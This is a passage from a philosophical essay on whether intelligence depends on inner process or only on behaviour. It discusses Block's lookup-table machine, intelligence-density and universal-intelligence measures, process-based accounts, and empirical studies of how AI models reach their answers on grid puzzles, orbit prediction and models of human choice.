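A definition of intelligence could exclude the table because of its size. Pruss (2024) agrees with Block that matching a conversation to a database isn't thinking, and proposes limiting the machine's memory to within a factor of ten of a human's. Block discusses a similar proposal, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under that proposal, a system that replies sensibly is intelligent only if it avoids a combinatorial explosion, in which each additional step multiplies the resources needed.

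These proposals exclude the table, but they also imply Block's conclusion that inner workings matter. Two machines could give the same replies, yet only one would count as intelligent because of how it works inside. Block adds that Dennett's condition is ambiguous. If it means postponing the combinatorial explosion for long enough, some version of Block's machine might pass. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might fail, since the human brain may also use methods that work only because the problems it faces are small enough.

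Block also doubts that small size would be sufficient for intelligence. A computer might predict someone's replies by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It could do this for years by solving the same equations repeatedly, without a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks such a machine would be calculating particle paths, not doing philosophy, even if the person was. But he calls this merely arguable, and it is much less clear than the lookup-table case, because the machine's states would at least change in step with hers.

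### Intelligence density

Choi's definition turns the objection to size into a number. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) ÷ C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help describe the other. C(S) is the system's description length, which covers the program and all its stored data. The logarithm is base 2 when C is measured in bits.

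For example, a table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits in total, so its density is log₂(100) ÷ 700, or about 0.01. The usual algorithm for long multiplication needs the same table plus roughly 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers, so its description length is about 800 bits. For numbers of n digits, there are 10²ⁿ possible questions, and log₂ of that is about 6.6n. Choi counts each question as a separate output even when the answers are the same, as with 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, but this makes little difference to the logarithm. Applying his method to longer numbers gives the following densities.

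| Digits in each number | Table | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.083 |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.83 |

For one-digit numbers, the table is slightly shorter than the algorithm, because the algorithm contains the same table plus rules that only matter for longer numbers. Each additional digit makes the table a hundred times larger, while the algorithm stays the same. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its description length stays fixed while the number of its independent outputs grows without limit, which means its density also grows without limit. Block's machine, with 10⁴⁰⁰ replies of about 1,300 bits each, has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

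The growth in density matters more than the density at any one size. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25, which the multiplication algorithm reaches only with numbers of about 30 digits. Choi denies that the gate knows anything, because it can never handle more than two bits. He also denies that a circuit for adding numbers of a fixed length knows addition, since longer numbers need a larger circuit. Many people would be reluctant to group that circuit with the lookup table. Choi does put them in different classes, since the circuit grows only in proportion to the number of digits and its density stays constant, while the table's density collapses.

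Density has two weaknesses as a definition of intelligence. The first is that it rewards variety regardless of the quality of the outputs. Choi accepts that a source of truly random outputs technically meets his criterion, and he relies on a separate standard of correctness to handle that case. But a program that repeats whatever it receives also meets the criterion and is always correct in the domain of repeating things, though few people would call it intelligent.

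The other weakness is that the table's density changes with how the table is described. A short program could generate the whole table of products, so the table's shortest description is hardly longer than the algorithm. Choi can give the table a low density only by counting the entries as the machine stores them. His measure therefore depends on how a system stores its information as well as on what it can do. In Block's terms this is a modest form of psychologism, because the measure reflects only the amount of machinery, not what the machinery does.

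### Choi's proof and the length of the test

Choi also offers a proof that a table could not pass. It concerns the rulebook in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. A questioner can ask for the product of any two whole numbers, so a table would need infinitely many entries, which a finite book cannot hold. The arithmetic part of the book must therefore be an algorithm.

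The reasoning is valid, but it assumes a test with no limit on the length of the questions. Block's test lasts an hour, so only finitely many multiplication questions can be typed, and his table contains them all. Choi acknowledges that the challenge seems to survive for bounded tests. He answers that a table will fail at questions that combine domains in ways it hasn't explicitly stored, and that it would be too large for the universe. The first answer doesn't apply to Block's machine, which stores every combination that fits into the hour, and the second is again about what is physically possible.

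One might then object that a fair test should have no fixed length. Block replies that people couldn't pass an endless test either. Few could keep going for ninety years and none for five hundred, so intelligence can't require the ability to converse indefinitely.

A person still seems to differ from a lookup table, since she stops because she dies and the table stops because it runs out of entries. Someone who knows long multiplication can multiply longer numbers if given more paper, but blank tape adds no entries to a table. Block readily concedes that people probably have an unlimited capacity that his machine lacks, if we ignore death, boredom and limits of memory. But he points out that this claim requires separating a person's way of processing language from her memory and motives, which a behaviourist is not entitled to do. The reachability view has a similar problem, because what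 an agent could do with more time and memory depends on which algorithm it would run.

### Whose intelligence the replies show

Block says that all the intelligence his machine exhibits is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to be a chess genius until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

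A behaviourist could use this against Block by arguing that if the programmers' intelligence shows in the replies, the test has correctly detected intelligence and is wrong only about where it is. Block responds by comparing the machine with a two-way radio. A radio also produces sensible replies, but the person at the other end has to hear the questions. The programmers never hear them, and may have died long before the test. The machine therefore has the capacity to respond but not the intelligence, a combination the definition rules out.

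Block thinks this reasoning still allows some programmed machines to be intelligent. In his view, if programmers give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, what it then works out is its own achievement. McDermott makes a similar point about game-playing programs that find winning lines their programmers could never have seen.

In a footnote, Block imagines the same table arising by cosmic accident, without any programmers, and he thinks it would be just as unintelligent. If so, the table must lack intelligence because its processing is so simple, not because of its origin. Such an accident is so unlikely that sensible conversation is still excellent evidence of intelligence in either the speaker or whoever prepared the replies, though it is weaker evidence about which of them has it.

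### Turning an intelligent program into a table

McDermott doesn't accept Block's argument, though he notes that almost everyone who hears it does. His objection is the most direct because he questions whether the table is unintelligent.

He starts by assuming that a computer program could model a person's thinking, leaving conscious experience aside. A program that models Aunt Bertha would run a loop in which it reads the judge's message, updates its beliefs and composes a reply. Programmers often use software to speed up programs by "unrolling" such loops, which turns three repetitions of a step into three copies written one after another. Because the test lasts an hour and the judge's possible messages are finite, software could in principle unroll Bertha's whole loop into a gigantic series of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that", which would be equivalent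 to Block's table.

None of these changes affects what the program would say, and nobody has to think up any replies. McDermott asks when the program would stop being intelligent if the original was. He finds no plausible point, so he concludes that we cannot simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent too.

Multiplication suggests an answer. Software could unroll a program that does long multiplication on three-digit numbers into a table of a million products, and the program would give the same answers at every stage. But to replace "12 × 12" with 144, the software has to multiply 12 by 12. There may be no single stage at which the program stops multiplying, just as there is no single grain whose removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap. By the end, though, the software has done all the multiplying in advance, and the finished table only retrieves the results. Similarly,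 Bertha's thinking might all have taken place while the software was working out her replies.

McDermott also argues by small steps that a table written by people should not be allowed to compete. If an actor answers the judge live, the actor, not a machine, is taking the test. The same is true if a crowd of actors prepares replies to every possible message one turn ahead, or two, or fifty. At fifty turns the actors have written the whole table, and by McDermott's reasoning the judge is still talking to them after a delay. But the actors' table could match the unrolled program's table entry for entry. McDermott would then disqualify the actors' table and take the program's seriously as a thinker, although both run the same way. Block's position is simpler, because he judges both tables by how they work.

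McDermott is more convincing when he warns against arguing from the image of a clerk looking things up. A person who finds square roots in a printed table may not understand what a square root is, but that person is only one part of the system. McDermott thinks it is a fallacy to credit a whole computer with the understanding of whichever part we compare to a person. He also points out that a tree of all the possible conversations doesn't specify a mechanism. The same tree describes how any program behaves over the hour, including one that works out each reply when it is needed. The tree alone therefore can't support Block's argument, which depends on his account of how the machine searches its tape.

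### Whether the machine's behaviour is at fault

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine is not intelligent, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If he is right, a behaviourist can deny that the machine is intelligent without looking inside it.

The typing machine's programmers fixed every sentence before the conversation began, so it can type that it is raining but can't check the window, and it can't discuss this morning's news. These limits give behaviourists a strong reply to the typing machine. Block answers the point about the news by saying that a castaway who has heard nothing for twenty-five years can still be intelligent. His robot better answers the wider objection. It has a stored response for every sequence of sights and sounds, so it would say that it was raining when it saw rain, and would then fetch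 an umbrella. To make the same reply to the robot, a behaviourist would have to name something that an intelligent being would do and the robot would not, and Block has designed the robot so that there is no such thing.

### Tables and universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure Υ depends only on an agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action after every possible history. A table can store that rule. In the coin game, for example, one player counts heads and changes the guess if the coins look biased. A table can reproduce this player's policy by listing "guess one" for histories that look fair and "guess two" for histories in which nearly every coin came up heads. An observer would see the table learn from experience, although its entries never change.

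A table that listed the action a general agent would take after every possible history would have the same Υ as the agent, so the success view implies that the two are equally general. Choi regards his own measure and Υ as complementary, and takes Υ to measure the capacity to supply a suitable mechanism for each new environment. But Υ depends only on results, so an agent that supplies a new mechanism gets the same score as a table that has stored the agent's actions.

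This table would have to be infinite, since there is no longest history. A finite table might copy the agent for m rounds and then repeat one fixed action forever. If only finitely many observations and rewards are possible in each round, some finite table can do this, and its loss has a limit:

Υ(agent) − Υ(table) ≤ Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · R(μ, m)

Here R(μ, m) is the reward the agent can still expect in environment μ after round m. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, so R shrinks towards zero in every environment as m grows. The weights add up to at most 1, so the whole sum also shrinks towards zero. A long enough finite table can therefore come arbitrarily close to the agent's score.

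Suppose there are only two environments, with weights of 0.25 and 0.125, and the agent earns the full reward in both, for a score of 0.375. The first gives all its reward within ten rounds, and the second gives its reward only in round 1,000. A table that lasts 100 rounds scores 0.25, and one that lasts 1,000 rounds matches the agent's 0.375. In the full set of environments, no finite table is guaranteed to match the agent, because a very short program can postpone all reward until round 10¹⁰⁰.

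A defender of the success view can accept that the infinite table is as general as the agent it copies. "General" would then describe how widely a system succeeds, and "intelligent", in Block's sense, would describe whether it thinks, so the table could be general without thinking. The drawback is that "general intelligence" would no longer imply any thought. Legg and Hutter, who have no objection to gigantic tables, seem willing to accept this.

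The defender can also accept that a finite table fails beyond its length, and rank it below the agent for that reason without looking inside. This doesn't help with Block's original case, where every task ends within the hour and the table succeeds wherever a person does. A large enough table would also match everything the person could do in an eighty-year lifetime. Anyone who wants to rank the person higher has to count something besides results, such as the memory that Pruss would limit or the description length that Choi measures.

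## Process as what intelligence consists in

Ned Block argued that a machine that looks up every reply isn't intelligent, but he left open which inner workings intelligence requires. Someone who agrees with him could require a machine to follow the same steps as a human mind, or require only that it solve problems by trying, failing and revising.

### The same outputs and the same steps

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways in which a computer model can match a mind. The model is weakly equivalent to the mind if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm and functional architecture. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* explains that the functional architecture provides the primitive operations from which algorithms are made.

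Suppose a child uses long multiplication to work out 23 × 14. A program that adds up fourteen 23s gets the same answer by a different algorithm, so it is only weakly equivalent to the child. Another program also uses long multiplication, but it works out 4 × 3 by adding, while the child remembers that the answer is 12. Its basic operations differ from the child's, so it isn't strongly equivalent either.

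Pylyshyn proposed that something belongs to the functional architecture if a person's goals and beliefs cannot influence it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. By Pylyshyn's test, whatever causes the illusion is a fixed capacity rather than a strategy the person has chosen.

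Pylyshyn needed a strict standard because he wanted to explain human psychology. According to Penguin Random House's description of *Computation and Cognition*, he treated the idea that minds compute as a literal hypothesis, not a convenient metaphor. He also denied that psychology is simply about predicting behaviour, pointing out in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) that we can already predict how fast people will accelerate if they fall off a building.

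Strong equivalence is too strict a test of intelligence. One person might work out 25 × 16 by long multiplication, while another notices that four 25s make 100 and that there are four such groups. They are not strongly equivalent, but both can multiply. A machine with different hardware is even less likely to share a particular person's methods.

A less strict option is to require a certain kind of inner structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thought needs representations made of parts, much as sentences are made of words. Many different algorithms could use such representations.

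### Attempting, failing and revising

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, propose a standard between Pylyshyn's two. They rename his strict standard "hard equivalence" and reject it as neither attainable nor desirable for AI. They also reject weak equivalence, because it ignores process. They reuse his term "strong equivalence" for their own standard, under which two systems are equivalent to the extent that they share seven features of process, even if each realises them differently.

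On this view, intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising. A finished proof is only a trace of that process, because it leaves out the approaches the mathematician abandoned. Language models learn mostly from such traces and produce more of them.

The seven features are:

- **Generative trial and revision.** The solver makes many attempts and improves on those that fail, as an inventor does with prototypes.
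- **Temporal extension.** The solver returns to the same material on different occasions and reworks earlier results. A scientist may spend months on one question in this way.
- **Engagement with uncertainty.** The solver notices when a problem is badly specified and holds back from a confident answer, like someone who says "I'm not sure yet" and looks for more information.
- **Feedback with the medium.** The material changes the course of the work. A cook tastes a dish and departs from the recipe.
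- **Value-laden framing.** The solver judges which problems are worth working on, such as which task really matters on a busy day.
- **Social and dialogical accountability.** The solver has to answer other people's challenges. In traditional Jewish study, for example, two partners argue over a passage of the Talmud.
- **Formative dimension.** The work changes the person who does it, as years of driving give someone a feel for the road.

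Richardson and colleagues describe these as aspects of a single cycle. The solver tries something and meets resistance from the material or from other people. If the resistance shows that the solver has misunderstood the problem, the solver revises its understanding and tries again.

They explicitly use "intelligence" to mean the activity itself, not a stored competence. This makes part of their thesis true by definition, since any activity consists of what happens during it. But Block, like Legg and Hutter, uses the word to mean an ability, which a chess player still has while asleep. Their thesis conflicts with the success view only if it also applies to abilities, meaning that a system with the same abilities but a different process would be less intelligent.

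Their evidence about abilities comes mainly from education. In one field experiment, secondary-school students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more mathematics practice problems. After the researchers removed the tool, these students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In randomised trials with 1,222 participants, people who had used AI help for 10 to 15 minutes later solved fewer problems without it.

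These results suggest that people build skills by making their own attempts, but they don't show that a skill consists in making attempts. Lifting weights makes people strong, but someone could become just as strong in another way.

### What current AI systems carry out

Richardson and colleagues assessed nine kinds of AI system, from the prompting methods of 2022 to recent agents that write code or propose scientific hypotheses. They judged whether each kind carries out a feature, only displays it (its output makes the feature seem present when it isn't), or does neither.

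| Feature | Kinds that carry it out | Kinds that only display it | Kinds that do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal extension | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Engagement with uncertainty | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Feedback with the medium | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Value-laden framing | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Accountability | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Formative dimension | 0 | 3 | 6 |

No kind of system carries out more than two of the features. Coding agents get credit for feedback because they change their plans when a test fails, but not for framing, because they don't reconsider what the task is. Systems that propose hypotheses display framing without carrying it out, because they rank their ideas by fixed criteria within a goal set by a person.

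An agent that saves notes and reads them later only displays temporal extension. To carry it out, the solver itself would have to retain what it learned instead of relying on a file. Richardson and colleagues did not rate experimental agents that update their own weights (the numbers a network learns in training), because nobody has tested whether those agents approach new problems differently.

These ratings are judgements by Richardson and colleagues, who state that they generated and analysed no data. Some of the judgements rest on other people's experiments. For example, several studies found that a model's written reasoning often fails to reflect the computation behind its answer. But when a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model relies on the written steps to reach its answer. Richardson and colleagues therefore credit reasoning models with trial and revision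 only on hard tasks.

### The proposed audits

To replace such judgements with measurements, Richardson and colleagues propose "process audits", which would give people and machines the same tasks and score how they go about them. They describe four tests:

- The solver gets a problem with too little information, worded as if it had a single answer. For example, "A train leaves at noon. When does it arrive?" A good solver notices what is missing.
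- New information arrives halfway through a task, and the audit checks whether the solver changes its approach.
- Someone disputes the solver's current answer. The solver should deal with the objection instead of simply giving in or writing more.
- The solver returns to the same problem or a related one in a later session, without its records of the first. For people, the gap would be weeks or months.

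Nobody has run the full set of tests. Existing benchmarks cover parts of three of them, but researchers have not used these benchmarks to compare people and machines on the seven features. In the closest experiment, Rmus and colleagues gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and leading AI agents. Measures of process distinguished the two groups even on tasks where they performed equally well. This shows that differences in process can be measured, but not that the people were more intelligent.

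The paper predicts that a system designed to carry out a feature will score higher on the audit for that feature than the system it replaces, even when their outputs are equally good. If so, the audits would measure something that ordinary benchmarks miss, but whether it is part of intelligence would remain a conceptual question. The paper also conjectures that improving outputs alone may produce a system that comes close to human-level general intelligence without achieving it.

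### Parts that a system must contain

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* also bases its definition on process, but it requires certain parts instead of a cycle of activity. It names five:

- a single representation that combines at least two kinds of input, one of which the system acquires through its own actions
- built-in drives from which the system derives its own goals
- knowledge organised so that one piece can change without retraining the whole system
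- specialised modules that influence one another
- a central control that monitors and corrects the system's own thinking

The paper adds a sixth property, interconnectedness, but has no independent way to measure it.

A system's level is the number of parts it has, as long as it also has any parts those depend on. A leading language model that handles text and images reaches level 1 at most, while Soar and LIDA, two older designs for modelling the whole mind, each reach level 3. These ratings come from published descriptions, not tests. The paper accepts that the language model is far more capable, and argues that capability and inner organisation no longer go together. But it calls this a scale of artificial general intelligence, and it is odd for such a scale to rank much less capable systems higher.

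The paper's main argument against definitions based on performance is that they give "no guidance about what to build". This is true, but it isn't clearly a fault. We could define a cure for malaria as a treatment that removes the parasite without seriously harming the patient. Chemists couldn't use this definition to choose which molecule to try, but they could use it to check whether a molecule worked. If the definition named a molecule, it would exclude every other cure. Chemists get guidance from theories of how the parasite works, and AI researchers can similarly use theories of the mind without putting them into the definition of intelligence.

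A defender of the paper could answer that researchers build systems to do well on what they measure, so a field that measures only performance will neglect mechanisms. This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but a system could still be intelligent without the listed ones.

Like François Chollet, the paper objects that a test score reflects both ability and exposure to the material. But Chollet's remedy, measuring how efficiently a system learns, doesn't require the system to have any particular parts.

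### The Chinese room

In the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle devised in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The rulebook is in English and covers only how to manipulate the symbols, yet his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that even if the man memorised the instructions, so that the whole system was inside him, he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

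Even if Searle is right, we can't use his argument to decide which kind of program is intelligent, because it applies to every program. The man in the Chinese room might follow instructions to draft a reply, look for faults, discard it and try again, but he would understand no more Chinese than before.

Searle's argument also puts no limit on what the room can do, so a program could have general intelligence without understanding anything if general intelligence means success across many goals. David Deutsch thinks it means being able to explain things, which requires understanding. On that definition, Searle's argument would imply that running a program is never enough for general intelligence. Deutsch rejects that conclusion because he thinks some program could do whatever a brain does.

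### Whether the features are human habits

The seven features may describe how human scholars and artists happen to work. An intelligent creature that lived alone would have nobody to answer to and might have little need to ask which problems were worthwhile.

Richardson and colleagues reply that the cycle also occurs in other species. When a honeybee swarm looks for a new home, scouts advertise possible sites with dances and signal rival scouts to stop. The swarm commits to a site only as evidence builds up. A slime mould, a single cell without a nervous system, avoids ground it has already explored by sensing the slime it left there.

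However, the paper applies a looser standard to animals than to machines. It counts ants' trails as temporal extension even though they are stored on the ground, but treats an AI agent's notes as only displaying that feature. It also counts it as framing when natural selection defines a good nest site, but not when people set an AI system's goals. If Richardson and colleagues applied one standard to both, either the insects would lose these features or some AI systems would gain them.

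*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* replies instead that the human brain counts as evidence because it is the only system known to have general intelligence, though the paper allows that machines might get the same abilities in other ways. But a single example can show only that a set of parts is enough, not that each part is necessary.

### Solving a problem at once

According to a famous story, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss was asked at school to add the numbers from 1 to 100. He saw that they form fifty pairs that each add up to 101, and immediately wrote down 5,050. A classmate who added the numbers one by one, making mistakes and correcting them, would have attempted, failed and revised far more than Gauss did. Calling the classmate more intelligent for that reason would be absurd. Yet Richardson and colleagues accept that a solver with a worse answer could score higher on their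 features if it went through a fuller process.

They could point out that quick insight usually depends on earlier practice. A mathematician who sees a proof at once has probably spent years on proofs that failed. But if earlier practice counts, a machine's training should count too. Richardson and colleagues themselves say that reinforcement learning follows the same cycle, and many current AI systems have had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

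A better reply is that the problem was too easy for Gauss. Intelligence might require the ability to revise when a first attempt fails, and someone can have that ability without using it on every problem. An audit would then have to give each solver problems hard enough that its first attempt fails. This version of the theory is more plausible, but it concerns an ability and no longer identifies intelligence with the activity. It is also closer to the success view, since an agent that can't recover from a failed attempt will do worse on hard problems.

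On the efficiency view, failed attempts are a cost, so a fuller process would usually count against the solver.

### Whether an audit looks inside

A process audit scores what a solver does between receiving a problem and giving its final answer, such as the drafts it writes and how it responds to objections. All of this is behaviour, so two agents with the same policy would get the same score whatever happened inside them. Block's programmers could have stored false starts and corrections in their table as easily as good answers.

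Richardson and colleagues could reply that a process can be observed. Someone who watches a painter make and discard studies learns more than someone who sees only the finished painting. This is a good reason to score more than final answers. But this reply makes their theory a claim about which behaviour matters, whereas Block held that two systems with identical behaviour could differ in intelligence.

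*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* comes closer to a test of inner workings. To show that a trained network has one of the required parts, researchers would have to find the internal features responsible for it, then disable or alter them and see whether the expected behaviour changes. The paper also proposes behavioural tests and defends them as evidence of structure. For example, it argues that a system can revise a single piece of knowledge without retraining only if its knowledge is stored in separate, accessible pieces. Passing such a test is reasonable evidence about a real machine, but an imaginary lookup table could still give the same replies as a system that had revised its knowledge.

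Behaviour may not be enough to identify people's inner processes either. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* concludes that researchers must study the procedures the human mind uses together with the brain processes that carry them out.

### Intelligence or generality

The seven features do not measure breadth. A bee swarm goes through the cycle when it chooses a nest, but it can't apply the same process to chess or medicine. A person who spent a lifetime revising a single theory might show all seven features without being good at anything else. Even if Richardson and colleagues are right about intelligence, they still need to show that these features make intelligence general.

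*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* connects generality with inner organisation by arguing that general intelligence comes from integrating specialised abilities. It cites Krakauer's analysis of 39 AI models on 14 benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for as much as 92% of the differences in scores until early 2024. That share later fell to about 64% as companies released models that specialised in reasoning. The paper concludes that AI systems have become more specialised, not more general.

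But these percentages measure how models differ, not how much each can do. Suppose one early model scores 40 on each of two tests, and another scores 60 on each. A single factor explains the whole difference between them. Of two later models, one scores 90 on the first test and 80 on the second, and the other scores 80 and 90. The later models differ only in what they are best at, yet each beats both early models on both tests.

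In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a model is domain-general depends partly on its procedure. They call a model domain-general only if it performs well on tasks with different structures, and they include the model's procedure in the description of a task. Their example is Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that compares tasks without error. It would find the two experiments in each of the 12,720 possible pairs identical, because Centaur always reads the beginning of a story about an experiment and predicts how the story continues. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur is not domain-general, however many experiments it covers.

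This definition penalises an agent for having one method that works everywhere. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, always chooses its actions by the same calculation, so the demon would count it as performing only one task. The result also depends on the level of description. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out that separate parts of a large network may well handle different tasks. The network might then count as using many procedures if we describe its parts, but only one if we describe it as predicting text. Similarly, a brain could seem to do one thing if we described it only as neurons sending signals.

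Revision may simply make an agent more general, because an agent that notices when it has misunderstood a problem has a better chance on tasks that nobody prepared it for. Defenders of the success view could accept this without changing their definition. Researchers could test it by comparing how agents that do and don't revise perform on new tasks.

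## Whether the route shows in performance on new tasks

If agents that revise their work do better on new tasks, that is a reason to look at how an agent works, but it does not show that revision is part of intelligence. Similarly, a mathematics teacher might ask pupils to show their working because she expects a pupil who used a bad method to get the next problem wrong, or because she thinks a bad method deserves fewer marks even if it never gives a wrong answer.

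Her first reason depends on the claim that how an agent reaches its results is evidence of what it will be able to do next. Her second depends on the claim that the route is part of what general intelligence is, so it matters even between two agents that would do exactly the same things in every possible situation.

Experiments can test only the evidential claim. The constitutive claim is about agents that never behave differently from each other. Researchers may still find an internal difference between such agents, but experiments cannot show whether it should count as a difference in general intelligence.

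To support the evidential claim, researchers need to learn something about an agent's route and then use it to predict performance better than they could from test scores. Many studies instead infer the route from a failure. Such a study can correct an inflated view of a system, but it supports the evidential claim less, because the researchers knew about the failure before they knew about the route.

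### Right answers from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers AI models gave to puzzles with the rules the models stated for them. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles in the style of François Chollet's ARC test, each built around a simple concept such as "inside and outside". The solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The researchers judged whether each stated rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or did not fit them.

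In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This fitted all the examples, but the code numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found the least common colours and chose the one with the second-smallest code number, which happened to be right.

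The models received the grids as numbers and could use the programming language Python. People saw the grids as pictures.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people but was much more likely to be right for the wrong reason. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure for such rules would be about 26%, close to o3's. People might also have relied on code numbers if they had seen numbers instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this.

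A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. They also found that a score can underestimate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it produced the correct grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time.

A rule that fits by accident should fail on further grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen had either mastered or completely missed each puzzle's rule, it would have got all ten grids right on about 63% of the puzzles. If it had had an independent 63% chance on each grid, the figure would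 have been about 1%. A single correct grid is therefore weaker evidence of a general rule than it seems, although some of the errors may be mistakes in applying the right rule.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. The states for different puzzles grouped by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the puzzles had very different rules. The models had evidently learned some general concepts, but they could not apply them consistently. Finding a general concept inside a system is therefore not enough to predict that it will succeed.

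### Orbits and the law of force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets orbit the sun in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to problems the ellipses did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's law.

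Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It then predicted positions in solar systems that weren't in its training data, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions fit the true values perfectly. The researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

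The researchers also trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. By Newton's law, force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Most did not involve distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

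The comparison model had an advantage. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit but experience different forces, and the transformer may have been unable to work out the masses from the positions. This could explain scattered predictions, but it hardly explains formulas that leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues found more direct support for the evidential claim using the board game Othello. They trained several types of network to predict the next move, then gave them small learning tasks in which the right answer depended only on the current board. Some networks were better than others at treating two games alike when both had led to the same board. These networks also did better on three further tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces. However, the method examines only a network's behaviour, so it shows that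 behaviour on some new tasks predicts behaviour on others. Someone who ignores inner workings could accept that.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated labels, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly. Liu's team supplied ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors, and varied how many past positions it could use.

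They then tested how accurately they could read the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit from the network's internal states.

| Past positions available | Fit for force (R²) | Fit for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A network given two positions calculates forces, as Newton did, while one given a hundred fits an ellipse, as Kepler did. Researchers therefore have two networks that do the same job by different and largely known routes.

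The ellipse-fitting network predicted familiar orbits more accurately than the network that calculates forces, because noise in a few positions affects it less. Liu and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that only the network that calculates forces could cope with situations very unlike its training. If they are right, the less general network scored higher on the test.

### Predicting people's choices

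*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model of people's choices that Orr and colleagues do not consider domain-general. Binz and colleagues further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Richardson and colleagues report that, on tasks outside its training, the resulting model predicted choices better than models designed for those tasks.

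According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of the human mind because they take its success as a sign that it shares mechanisms with human thought. Critics tested this inference by changing the instructions that come with each task.

Suppose people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and are told to win as much as possible. Most will settle on the better machine. If they were told to win as little as possible, most would settle on the worse one. A model predicting their choices should change its prediction too if it understands the instructions, but the new instructions wouldn't affect the prediction of a model that only continues a pattern in earlier choices.

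Richardson and colleagues report that when the critics removed the instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still fitted the choices people had made under the real ones. In another test, small changes of wording changed how people understood a task, but the model still treated it as the same task. Centaur is therefore at most weakly equivalent to a person. Its success on new tasks gave too favourable a picture, because it could often do well on them without using the instructions.

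The critics found a situation in which two possible routes lead to different answers, so they did not have to look inside Centaur. This is often the easiest way to tell routes apart. It can't help with Ned Block's lookup table, because it works only when the routes produce different behaviour in some situation.

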